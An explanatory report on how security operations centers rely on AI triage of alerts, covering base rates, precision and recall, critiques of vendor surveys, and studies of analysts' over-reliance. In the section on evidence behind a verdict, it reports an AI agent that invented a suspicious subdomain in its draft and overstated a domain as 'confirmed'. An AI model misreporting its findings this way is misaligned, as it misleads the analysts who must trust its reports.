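# Reliance on AI-based alert triage in security operations

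## How alert triage works and what AI does in it

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. An organization can run its own SOC or hire one as a service. The team works from alerts, which detection tools send when recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. Triage is the first examination of an alert, and it ends when someone dismisses the alert as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. Alerts arrive faster than people can examine them, and *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that in many organizations nearly half go uninvestigated. Many SOCs now use AI systems for part of the examination and must decide how much to rely on the results.

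*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists several roles in a SOC, including analysts who examine alerts, engineers who maintain the detection tools, red teamers who look for blind spots in those tools, and managers who are responsible for the whole SOC. Analysts usually work in tiers. Tier 1 takes every incoming alert, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. Tier 1 analysts handle the most alerts and often have the least experience, and most AI triage products are designed for tier 1 work.

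### From log entry to closed alert

Firewalls, laptops, servers and applications log their activity. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers those logs in one place and analyzes them for signs of attack. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the SIEM compares activity with a baseline of normal business, applies rules and filters, and raises an alert when something matches. It can only analyze the logs it receives, so if an organization forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the SIEM will miss any activity recorded only on the other two.

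The alert then joins a queue, and a tier-1 analyst claims it. The analyst reads the alert, looks up its addresses and domains, writes down the findings, and decides whether to close the alert or pass it on. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou learned this routine by working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, 2026).

One of that SOC's alerts, from November 2025, shows what the looking-up involves. A signature fired because a machine on the network had made an encrypted connection to an address linked to a known backdoor. The investigation went as follows:

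- A search of the network logs confirmed traffic between the two addresses.
- VirusTotal, a service that pools the judgments of many antivirus engines, returned 17 detections out of 95 for the domain and none for the numerical address behind it.
- A second log store supplied the machine's internal address.
- The records of the system that hands out addresses turned that into a particular device, and the staff directory turned the device into an owner.

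The verdict was that attackers had probably compromised the machine, and the recommendation was to isolate it. An AI agent ran these lookups, but the researchers had modeled it on how analysts work by hand, one browser tab at a time. The work is slow because most lookups depend on the result of an earlier one.

Human investigations are often less orderly than this. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations in a commercial SOC. Ideally, an analyst checks whether the alert is relevant to the customer, what other alerts surround it, how the internal machine has been behaving, and what evidence there is of the attack itself. The analysts often relied on assumptions and skipped some of these checks. Human triage is therefore an imperfect baseline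 for judging AI.

### Why most alerts are harmless

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers, which are alerts that fire correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java may fire on a machine that runs an old version because an older business system needs it, and the organization has accepted the risk.

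In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing center. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks made up at least another 27%. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The data come from one SOC with an unusually open research network and leave out alerts from individual machines, so the exact shares will be different at a bank, though the imbalance will probably still be extreme.

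The fact that makes an alert harmless is often missing from the logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later fourteen-month study at a university SOC, reports that analysts closed 26 alerts as benign after an AI agent had called them uncertain. Fifteen came from one signature for Cloudflare tunnels, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Such tunnels might be alarming on a corporate network but are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool it could use to find out.

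SOCs also differ on what counts as an attack. The SOC Kersten and colleagues studied dismisses failed attempts against internet-facing machines and escalates successful ones. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from attackers scanning a website for hidden pages and weak points. Dismissing one of these scan alerts could be correct in that SOC but count as a missed attack in the test. This alone makes error rates from different studies hard to compare.

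### Why nobody reopens a dismissed alert

Tier-1 analysts decide which alerts the higher tiers see. If an analyst escalates a harmless alert, a tier-2 colleague loses some time investigating it but discovers the mistake. A wrongly dismissed alert isn't corrected this way. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review, and the attack behind it continues. The SOC may learn of the attack only when the attacker does something easier to detect or an outsider reports it.

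Even an escalated alert can go unanswered. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool had caught the malware. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Many SOCs do the same because so many alerts have turned out to be harmless that they don't trust software to act on them.

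### Four uses of AI

SOCs used classifiers before language models arrived. Engineers train a classifier on alerts that analysts have already triaged, using features such as the type of alert, its timing and the importance of the machine. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how a SOC can use the classifier's output to rank the queue or to suppress alerts that look benign. Ranking leaves the whole investigation to people, but with suppression they see only the alerts that get through the filter, so whoever sets the threshold has already decided to close some alerts unseen. Filters in production are typically allowed to suppress less than 2% of attack alerts.

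An assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. An analyst asks it to explain an obscure command or tidy the wording of a report, and it works from what the analyst pastes in. The analyst still chooses what to look up, gathers the evidence and reaches the verdict, although a wrong explanation of a command can lead to a wrong verdict.

An AI agent looks up the information needed to investigate an alert itself. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving quickly from question-answering chatbots toward such systems. The agent in the fourteen-month university study identifies what information is missing, calls a tool to get it, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it can draft a report with a recommendation. Its tools can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes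 nothing on the network. The analyst still decides the verdict, signs the report and takes responsibility. The analyst also has to check the draft, so the agent saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work by hand.

Other agents close alerts themselves. Microsoft's *Phishing Triage Agent* sorts the emails that employees report as suspicious into real threats and false positives. Its extension, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, also covers some identity and cloud alerts, in preview. In its marketplace listing, Microsoft describes an agent that classifies and resolves alerts autonomously and explains each decision in plain language. People choose which kinds of alert to hand over, deal with the threats that the agent confirms, and can correct it with feedback. They review the alerts it resolved as harmless only if the SOC has arranged for this.

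SOCs were automating actions before any of these agents existed. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms run prewritten playbooks that can, for instance, cut a machine off from the network. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may treat normal behavior as an incident and disrupt services. That kind of failure gets noticed because the people who lose access complain, but an agent that wrongly closes an alert disrupts nobody's work, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

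Whether an agent recommends or closes also depends on the analysts who use it. If an analyst approves every recommendation without reading it, an agent configured only to recommend is in effect closing alerts itself.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them come from real attacks. The table compares a hypothetical triage system with one that dismisses every alert.

| | Invented system | Dismiss everything |
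|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated | 8 | 0 |
| Attack alerts dismissed (missed attacks) | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts escalated (false alarms) | 40 | 0 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 950 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 17% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of attack alerts that triage escalates, here 8 of 10. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 8 of 48. Some researchers report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus recall.

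Dismissing every alert scores best on accuracy, at 99%, but catches no attacks. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equal errors, even though a missed attack may lead to the loss of a company's customer data and a false alarm only takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Looking only at the dismissals is just as misleading. The invented system is right in 950 of its 952 dismissals, or 99.8%, but still misses a fifth of the attack alerts.

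Real alerts are more imbalanced than those in the table. At the supercomputing center's attack rate of 0.01%, a million alerts would include 100 attack alerts. A system with the same error rates as the invented one would escalate 80 of them along with about 40,400 harmless ones, so roughly one escalation in 500 would be real. Ndichu and colleagues call this base-rate problem a primary driver of alert fatigue. It also creates a constant temptation to dismiss more alerts, which lowers recall.

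Recall covers only attacks that raised an alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against their data, 4 could not be detected from network alerts, so even perfect triage of those alerts would have missed them.

### Trust, reliance and the evidence behind a verdict

Trust is an attitude toward an AI system, while reliance is acting on its verdicts. They often go together, but an analyst with 200 alerts waiting may rely on a system she distrusts, and one who trusts it may still check every verdict. The difference matters for measurement. In the university study, analysts reused at least part of the agent's draft text in 98 of 108 reports, but their final verdict matched the agent's in only 72. Counting reused text alone would have overstated how far they relied on its judgment.

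*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites earlier research in which analysts preferred to build trust gradually by delegating low-risk tasks. This is sensible, provided someone checks the results. Over-reliance means acting on AI verdicts more than their accuracy warrants. Thurner and colleagues defined it more loosely for their interviewees, as excessive dependence that may reduce necessary human oversight, but did not specify how much dependence is excessive. Tying the term to accuracy sets that limit in principle. It also allows for the opposite mistake of relying on a tool too little, as Target's staff did with their detection tool.

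An analyst has two kinds of material for judging a particular verdict. The reasoning trace is the text the AI displays as its reasoning, whether written before the verdict, after it, or as a summary. The investigation record is a log, kept by software, of the AI's queries and the data they returned. In the backdoor case above, the record holds 17 detections out of 95 for the domain and none for the address. In its report, the agent called the domain a "confirmed" control server for the malware. That may well be correct, but the model chose the word "confirmed", and an analyst can only see how much evidence supports it by checking the record.

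An agent's draft can also include findings that no tool returned. In one ticket from the fourteen-month study, the agent listed a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. It looked like a genuine finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where the name had come from. By then, Banstola and colleagues had begun attaching screenshots of the pages each lookup visited. The tool software captured these, and the model could not have produced them because it handled only text. The record shows the agent's queries and their results, but not whether those were the right queries or how much the results influenced the verdict.

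An analyst can catch many such errors by reading the record and repeating the doubtful lookups, but this takes much of the time that the AI was meant to save. A SOC that wants to keep that time has to act on some verdicts that nobody has checked, and it needs to decide what would justify doing so.

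## What practitioner surveys show about trust and error

Most public evidence on how far SOCs rely on AI comes from surveys. At least ten appeared in 2026, and companies that sell AI security products paid for most of them. Surveys are a reasonable way to learn what security teams think and do. Vendors and journalists also cite them as evidence of how often AI is wrong, which is much harder to learn by asking people.

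### The 2026 SANS AI Survey

The survey with the most detail on errors comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners and, on a separate set of questions, 57 senior leaders. The share of practitioners' organizations actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, but 21% of those users are still experimenting, and another 33% have deployed AI but don't consider it essential.

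In 2026, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. The main shortcomings were false positives, trouble recognizing new kinds of threat, and hallucination, where a model produces false but confident-sounding output.

SANS also asked how many times in the past year an AI security tool had given guidance that led the team in the wrong direction. The answers were:

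- never: 32%
- 1 to 5 times: 23%
- 6 to 10 times: 20%
- 11 to 20 times: 13%
- more than 20 times: 9%

Another question asked how confident practitioners were in AI decisions made without human interaction.

| Type of decision | Share of practitioners selecting it |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage and prioritization | 37% |
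| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

Bromiley explains that AI does well at structured classification and struggles with new or context-dependent cases. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, he says practitioners should check AI output in proportion to the harm a mistake would cause them. He thinks practice can teach people how skeptical to be of a given output, but he doubts that a class can.

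The findings on measurement are the most worrying for triage. When SANS asked how teams judge whether AI is working, 45% said they track savings in time and cost, 41% the reduction in false-positive alerts, and 37% precision. Only 25% track recall, and 17% track the false-positive rate. An AI that dismissed every alert would do very well on the two most common measures. The true share tracking recall may be lower than 25%, because a team can calculate recall only if it looks for attacks among its dismissed alerts.

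Teams in the same survey also check AI in other ways: 52% review it periodically, 49% examine its part in past incidents, 41% run it in parallel with traditional systems, and 29% compare it with industry benchmarks. Because a review of past incidents starts from a known attack, it can't reveal attacks that nobody has discovered.

SOCs measured success poorly before they had AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a separate SANS survey of 444 people who work in security operations. For the tenth year running, their most common metric is the number of incidents handled, which 70% report, though only about 150 of the 444 answered the part of the survey on metrics. A rising count may mean that the SOC is catching more attacks or that more attacks are occurring.

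### How much weight the SANS figures can bear

The SANS survey records how many times AI guidance misled a team during the year, but not how many times the team used AI, so two teams with very different error rates could both answer "20 times". If one team used AI to examine every alert and received 100 alerts a day, it was misled about once in every 1,800 alerts. That volume is about the median in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey for the AI triage vendor Prophet Security (summarized in Kohgadai, 2026). If the other team asked a chatbot for help 40 times in the year, it was misled half the time.

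It's also unclear who answered "never". About 22% of practitioners worked in organizations that weren't yet actively using AI for security, but no more than 3% chose "I don't use AI" when SANS asked about misleading guidance. Either SANS asked only AI users, or some who answered "never" had no AI tool that could have misled them.

Reported shortcomings rose from 45% to 63%, but far more organizations were using AI in 2026, so more people could see it fail. The rise therefore doesn't show that AI got worse. If only active users had reported shortcomings, the rate among users would have fallen from 90% to about 81%. This estimate is rough because people running early trials may also have reported shortcomings. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor whose comments appear in Bromiley's report, also thinks the most likely explanation is that teams now use AI at a large enough scale to notice its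 faults.

SANS asked "how confident" respondents were but had them tick every task that applied, so its table of confidence by task does not show degrees of confidence. Someone who left a box blank may distrust AI at that task or may never have used it there. SANS also combined triage and prioritization in one option, so a practitioner who would let AI rank the queue but never close an alert could reasonably have ticked it. The 37% who did is therefore not the share who would accept unreviewed dismissals. The 30% who are confident in AI's ability to confirm a real threat may be closer to that share.

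The sample also limits the findings, because every respondent's organization already used AI or planned to, which leaves out organizations that had rejected it. Only 10% of respondents, or roughly 54 people, were SOC analysts. The rest included architects, managers and administrators, who may rarely see a triage verdict. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The report doesn't seem flattering to AI as a result, but a vendor can also benefit from the message that AI needs better validation.

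Swimlane, a security automation vendor, has stretched the results further. Its *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* subtracts the 63% who reported significant shortcomings from 100% and concludes that only 37% of practitioners trust AI. SANS did not ask practitioners whether they trust AI. A practitioner can know a tool's faults and still trust it for the jobs it does properly, and one who has seen no shortcomings may not have used it much. Swimlane is also a sponsor of the survey, according to SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026). By coincidence, 37% is also the share who were confident in unreviewed triage, so Swimlane's figure is easy to mistake for a survey result.

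### Different questions, different levels of trust

Two surveys from early 2026 produced different figures on the value of AI in a SOC. The research firm Omdia polled 500 security professionals in February and March for Rapid7, which sells managed security services, and 97% reported positive outcomes, according to Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026). At almost the same time, about 200 SOCs answered a survey for the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report. Of these, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some value or none, according to The Hacker News (2026). Both results could be accurate, since a team that got "some value" from AI would probably tell Omdia that the outcome was positive.

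The gap on triage is just as wide. In Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, a Sapio Research survey of more than 450 CISOs (chief information security officers) and SOC leaders, 97% are confident that AI can handle triage, compared with 37% in the SANS survey. But SANS specified that no human would be involved, while "handle" could include triage in which an analyst approves each verdict. Torq, which sells a platform for automating SOC work, also surveyed only leaders. Only 35% of its respondents use AI for triage. Torq blames the tools for the gap between confidence and use and offers its own as the remedy, but leaders may also be holding back because general confidence in AI isn't enough to justify letting it close their alerts.

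Survey results vary most on questions about autonomy. Two more vendors hired Sapio Research to ask about it. Arctic Wolf (2026) surveyed 1,350 security and IT decision-makers, and Exabeam (2025) surveyed 1,000 security professionals in 17 countries. Darktrace, which sells AI threat detection, and Strike48, which sells security agents, have also published figures. Infosecurity Magazine reports Strike48's latest survey.

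| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | The SOC grants AI full unsupervised autonomy | 0% |
| Bromiley | AI operates with very little oversight | 7% |
| Darktrace | AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% |
| Exabeam | The team trusts AI to act on its own | 29% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on Strike48 | Agents act with high or full autonomy | 30% |
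| Arctic Wolf | They trust AI with narrow actions such as blocking an address | 53% |
| Torq | They are comfortable with fully autonomous AI up to medium severity | 72% |

Some survey results describe what SOCs do, and others describe what people say they would accept. In practice, human approval is still the norm. Darktrace reports that 70% of SOCs let AI act only with a person's approval. In Strike48's survey, 47% have humans carry out or preapprove the agents' actions, and 23% let agents act within defined boundaries.

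Most of these questions are about actions that change something, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, so a question about autonomy may not cover it. In Kohgadai's summary, the most cautious 13% of teams limit AI to "read-only triage". But a SOC can still miss an attack if it accepts a read-only agent's dismissals. A separate question in the same survey addresses this risk more directly, and 57% of teams said they require a human to review every verdict before closure. The others presumably close at least some alerts without review. These answers come from the AI users, about 100 of the 250 respondents, so the 57% figure could easily be off by ten points.

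Companies sometimes change the wording of survey findings when they report them. Rapid7 (2026) reports in its press release that 92% of respondents consider human oversight essential, but on its blog it reports that 92% said AI enhances human analysts and doesn't replace them. A respondent could easily agree with one statement and not the other.

### Did deployment of agents double in six months?

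Strike48 found in May 2026 that 36% of security leaders had AI agents running in production, and its November survey reported 74%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

According to Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), the company polled 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors at large and mid-sized companies in May. In November it polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, at organizations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function. Including IT leaders or excluding organizations without security operations in the November poll could have affected the result.

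The wording also changed. The 36% had agents "running in production for at least one use case", while the 74% had "deployed the technology in their SOC", which might include a trial. In its press release, Strike48 instead described the same 36% as having agents in production for "a single use case". Respondents in May could evidently choose more than one answer, since the shares in production, in pilots and still researching add up to 116%.

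The May survey had only 100 respondents, so its figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way even if the sample was random, which is far too small to explain a 38-point jump. Adoption probably rose over the summer, but we can't tell from these two surveys by how much. A month before the November results, the threat intelligence company Flashpoint reported that only 25% of security teams were actively using agentic AI for defense and another 20% were running closed pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*.

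Crowley's SOC survey gives one reason such figures vary so much. While 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning tools, only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's operations. The other 43% use them without an agreed workflow, mostly through analysts turning to AI on their own initiative. People in such a SOC may give different answers about whether it has "deployed" AI. The lack of a workflow also means that in many SOCs nobody has decided which AI verdicts analysts may rely on, so each analyst decides alone.

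### Executives and analysts

People who buy AI tools tend to rate them more highly than people who use them. In Exabeam's 2025 survey, 71% of executives said AI had significantly improved their teams' productivity, compared with 22% of analysts. Only 10% of analysts trusted AI to act on its own, while 38% of executives would let it, according to Help Net Security's *One in three security teams trust AI to act autonomously*.

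Exabeam attributes the gap to the false positives and supervision that analysts deal with every day. That is plausible and consistent with the complaints in the SANS survey. But Exabeam deliberately left "AI" undefined, so an executive may have been thinking of a new agent and an analyst of an old classifier that fires too often. The survey also dates from February and March 2025, before many SOCs had agents. In Exabeam's later *AI Is Helping Security Teams* (2026), 88% said AI had improved their team's productivity, but the respondents were 134 visitors to the company's own booth at a trade show, so the result can't be used to update the earlier survey.

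The SANS surveys show gaps between leaders and practitioners too. Half of the leaders in the AI survey reported a formal AI risk management program, against 36% of practitioners who answered an identically worded question. The evidence is weak for Bromiley's claim that this is a real difference in perception. With 57 leaders, the margin of error on their figure is about 13 points, nearly the size of the gap. SANS also surveyed the two groups separately, so they may work for different organizations. To show that executives misjudge their own SOCs, a survey would need to match executives with analysts at the same employer.

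Omdia found, however, that executives were 1.6 times as likely as security operations managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their organization's data. Rapid7's press release calls the managers "frontline practitioners" and presents the finding as a gap in concern about AI governance. Both descriptions are a stretch. According to Rapid7, 41% of the sample were chief security officers or CISOs, 40% were operations managers, and only 3% were threat hunters and incident responders.

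Torq and Strike48 polled leaders, and Arctic Wolf polled decision-makers. SOC analysts were the largest single group in Crowley's survey, but they made up only 86 of its 444 respondents. Headlines saying that SOCs trust AI are therefore usually based on managers' answers. Managers' confidence may not track results closely either. In Arctic Wolf's survey, 96% of leaders were confident that their teams could keep up with today's threats, although 63% had suffered a significant incident in the past year.

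### How many alerts does nobody investigate?

Vendors often justify AI triage by pointing to the alerts that people never get to. If a SOC leaves much of its queue unreviewed, even an AI that makes mistakes could find attacks that would otherwise be missed. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the queue goes unreviewed, and the surveys disagree about that.

At the low end, Kohgadai reports that organizations leave an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, with a median of 22%. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites a 55% figure from Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents, but doesn't state how many people the company surveyed. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for Crogl, another vendor of security agents. Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts*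 (2026) reports that organizations detect and investigate 37% of their alerts, which leaves 63%, the highest of the three figures.

One reason for the spread is that "investigated" can mean anything from a glance to a thorough investigation. According to TechSpective, the average organization in Ponemon's survey has seven people responsible for 4,330 alerts a day. Investigating 37% of those would mean about 230 alerts per person, or about two minutes each on an eight-hour shift. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. Unless software does most of the investigating in Ponemon's organizations, their respondents must be counting alerts that someone only glanced at. Under a stricter definition, the share of alerts without a proper investigation would be higher than 63%.

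Prophet Security's respondents also receive far fewer alerts than Ponemon's, with a median of 100 a day and a mean of nearly 1,000. Averaging the companies' percentages gives each company equal weight, regardless of how many alerts it receives. If one company ignores 10% of 100 alerts and another ignores 60% of 10,000, the average is 35%, but together they ignore almost 60% of their alerts. Most respondents are probably estimating from memory, so a figure like 28% is less precise than it looks.

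Whether AI triage is an improvement can depend on whether analysts leave 28% or 63% of alerts unopened. Suppose analysts choose which alerts to open at random and never make a mistake on those they open. Their recall would be 72% if they left 28% unopened, and 37% if they left 63% unopened. An AI that examined every alert with 60% recall would do worse than the first group of analysts and much better than the second. Real analysts don't choose at random. If they open the most suspicious alerts first, their recall will be higher than these figures, and an AI will need higher recall to improve on it. A SOC can find its own share of unopened alerts by counting them in its queue, which should be much easier than measuring an AI's accuracy.

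Vendors have reason to prefer the larger numbers. Prophet Security (2026) rounds its 28% up to "One-Third" in the headline of its press release. The release also reports that 60% of respondents had an uninvestigated alert that "later became a material security incident". Kohgadai describes the result more mildly, saying that the alert later proved material, meaning it had risked exposing customer data, causing downtime or disrupting the business. Even so, 60% is a large share of teams to have found something serious among the alerts they skipped.

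### What teams want before they let AI act alone

In November, Strike48 asked security leaders what they would need before trusting an agent with autonomy. Their five most common requirements were:

- a track record of accuracy in their own environment (57%)
- a complete audit trail, covering what the agent did and which data it used (53%)
- technical limits that the agent cannot exceed, as opposed to instructions not to exceed them (46%)
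- a clearly bounded job for each agent (44%)
- a reliable way to undo any action (40%)

The last of these would help less with triage than with other tasks, because although a SOC can reopen a dismissed alert in seconds, somebody must first suspect that the dismissal was wrong.

Transparency came first in other surveys. In Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), 46% of leaders said full transparency into AI decision-making would build their confidence, compared with 41% for data privacy protections and 29% for human-in-the-loop controls. Proven accuracy is not among the four answers Torq published, although missed threats were the leaders' second-biggest concern. In Omdia's survey for Rapid7, 55% expected managed security providers to show them how AI makes decisions, and 52% wanted regular updates on its accuracy.

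"Transparency" is ambiguous here. Strike48's audit trail is close to an investigation record. A leader who asks to see how AI reaches its decisions may want that record or may be satisfied with a reasoning trace. None of these surveys separates the two, so they don't show how many leaders would accept a convincing explanation in place of a track record.

Teams also ask for stronger evidence of accuracy than many of them collect. More than half of the leaders in Strike48's survey want proven accuracy in their own environment, but only a quarter of practitioners in the SANS survey track recall. In Prophet Security's survey, 32% of teams test verdicts against labeled data or simulated attacks, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. Because the surveys used different samples and some teams combine several methods, these figures can't establish how many leaders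 fail to meet their own standard. Reliance on vendors seems to be growing. SANS found that 47% of organizations that assess outside AI providers also trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Checking an AI's work more carefully makes it look worse in a survey, because respondents can report only the mistakes somebody caught. Suppose one SOC has an accurate triage agent, and its analysts recheck a sample of the agent's dismissals every day and find 15 bad ones over a year. Another SOC has a much worse agent and never rechecks anything. Asked how often AI had misled them, the first would answer "11 to 20 times" and the second might well answer "never".

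This bias is strongest for missed attacks, which often go unnoticed. Analysts notice false alarms after wasting time on them, which may partly explain why practitioners complain about them so much. Surveys can therefore show that errors are common enough that about two-thirds of practitioners have noticed some, but they can't measure the error rate, and they probably undercount the most damaging errors.

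Prophet Security's survey came closest to asking about accuracy. Among its AI users, 30% said that the AI's verdicts agree with an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, 44% put agreement at 70% to 89%, and 22% at 50% to 69%. If these estimates are right, AI and analysts disagree often. Even high agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy. If an experienced analyst would escalate 5% of alerts, an AI that dismissed every alert would agree with the analyst 95% of the time. The analyst may also be wrong, so some agreement may reflect shared mistakes.

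Surveys can't show whether teams trust AI too much or too little. That would require measuring each team's trust alongside its own tool's error rate on the alerts it hands over. The 37% of SANS practitioners who are confident in unreviewed triage may include some with excellent tools and narrow, repetitive alerts, and others who have never checked how accurate their tools are.

Respondents are more reliable when they describe their own practices, such as which metrics they track or whether a person has to approve closing an alert. But managers may know the rules better than they know how analysts follow them. A manager who reports that a human reviews every verdict may not know whether the night-shift analyst reads each one before approving it.

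## How analysts use AI verdicts and when they over-rely on them

Researchers have interviewed practitioners, read what analysts typed into a chatbot, and compared an agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed. These methods come closer than surveys to showing what analysts do with AI verdicts. Most experiments on over-reliance come from outside security.

### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

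Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models. Each sketched an ideal workflow built around a model and then had to argue against it.

The interviewees were most willing to delegate language tasks. They used models to draft incident reports, summarize news about attackers and their methods, and interpret logs from devices they had never seen. Most refused to hand over core security decisions. One red teamer said of letting a model raise alerts, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." They were more open to AI triage, which they considered feasible and valuable, but a majority wanted it to assist analysts rather than make the decisions.

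Their main complaint was that models lack information about the organization. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like theft and the model had no access to the backup schedule. These false alarms only waste time, but if someone fixes them by instructing the model to treat large overnight transfers as backups, it may also label a real theft at night as benign.

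The CISO of a firm with more than 150,000 employees said it already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. These alerts are a sensible place to start because they are narrow and repetitive. Thurner and colleagues collected opinions, not performance data, so we don't know how many of the model's verdicts are wrong.

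The same CISO summed up how the work had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." False alarms wear people out when they have to examine every alert. Having an AI examine the alerts first reduces the time people spend on false alarms, but they may never see an alert that the AI wrongly dismisses. A majority of the interviewees therefore wanted models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to humans, although this would give people many more harmless alerts to check.

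Interviewees rated five risks listed by the researchers, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. This shows that practitioners consider it serious, but not that it is common. A few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. They blamed heavy workloads, exhaustion and inexperience, and some said analysts feel less personally accountable for a decision they share with an AI.

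One manager described how people get into the habit of skipping review. They use a model in daily life and it works, so they start using it at work, where it also works. One day they skip the review because that's easier, then they skip it again, and eventually the model is making the decisions without anyone having chosen to let it.

Most interviewees proposed human verification as the remedy, but it depends on the same busy people who have started skipping reviews. Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought models were most useful to junior analysts. If both are right, the analysts whom models help most are also the least able to check the output. Other safeguards were mostly still plans. Nearly everyone mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question,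 but only one person reported using it.

Practitioners say similar things in unprompted online posts. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analyzed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025, nearly all of them from one cybersecurity forum. Posters mostly described using models as decision support, and only five posts described giving a model full control of a class of routine tasks. Most opinions about what the models can do were positive, but 55 of the 58 posts with an opinion on reliability were negative.

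Triage and incident response were the most discussed uses of AI, but they accounted for only 18% of the Reddit posts about uses already adopted, behind scripting (28%) and reporting (26%). The researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users may be more enthusiastic about new technology than most practitioners.

Some of the posts show how easily analysts go from using AI for help to letting it decide. One team has a model assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to a person, so the model dismisses the rest. A senior analyst reported cutting average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two while still insisting on verification. An analyst can check in two minutes whether a summary makes sense, but can't repeat a 45-minute investigation. Another 18 posts praised models for removing false alarms, though the posters probably couldn't tell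 whether the models had also removed alerts about real attacks.

### What analysts asked a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied logs of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a managed security provider, sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a command found on a machine would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Of the roughly 950 queries about commands, 3% were requests for a verdict, all from seven analysts.

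CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers led the study, took this to mean that analysts prefer evidence and context that support their own decisions. That may be true, but analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for verdicts on alerts it couldn't investigate. It had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and eSentire had told analysts not to share sensitive data with it. The study also predates today's agents, which give verdicts whether or not anyone asks for them.

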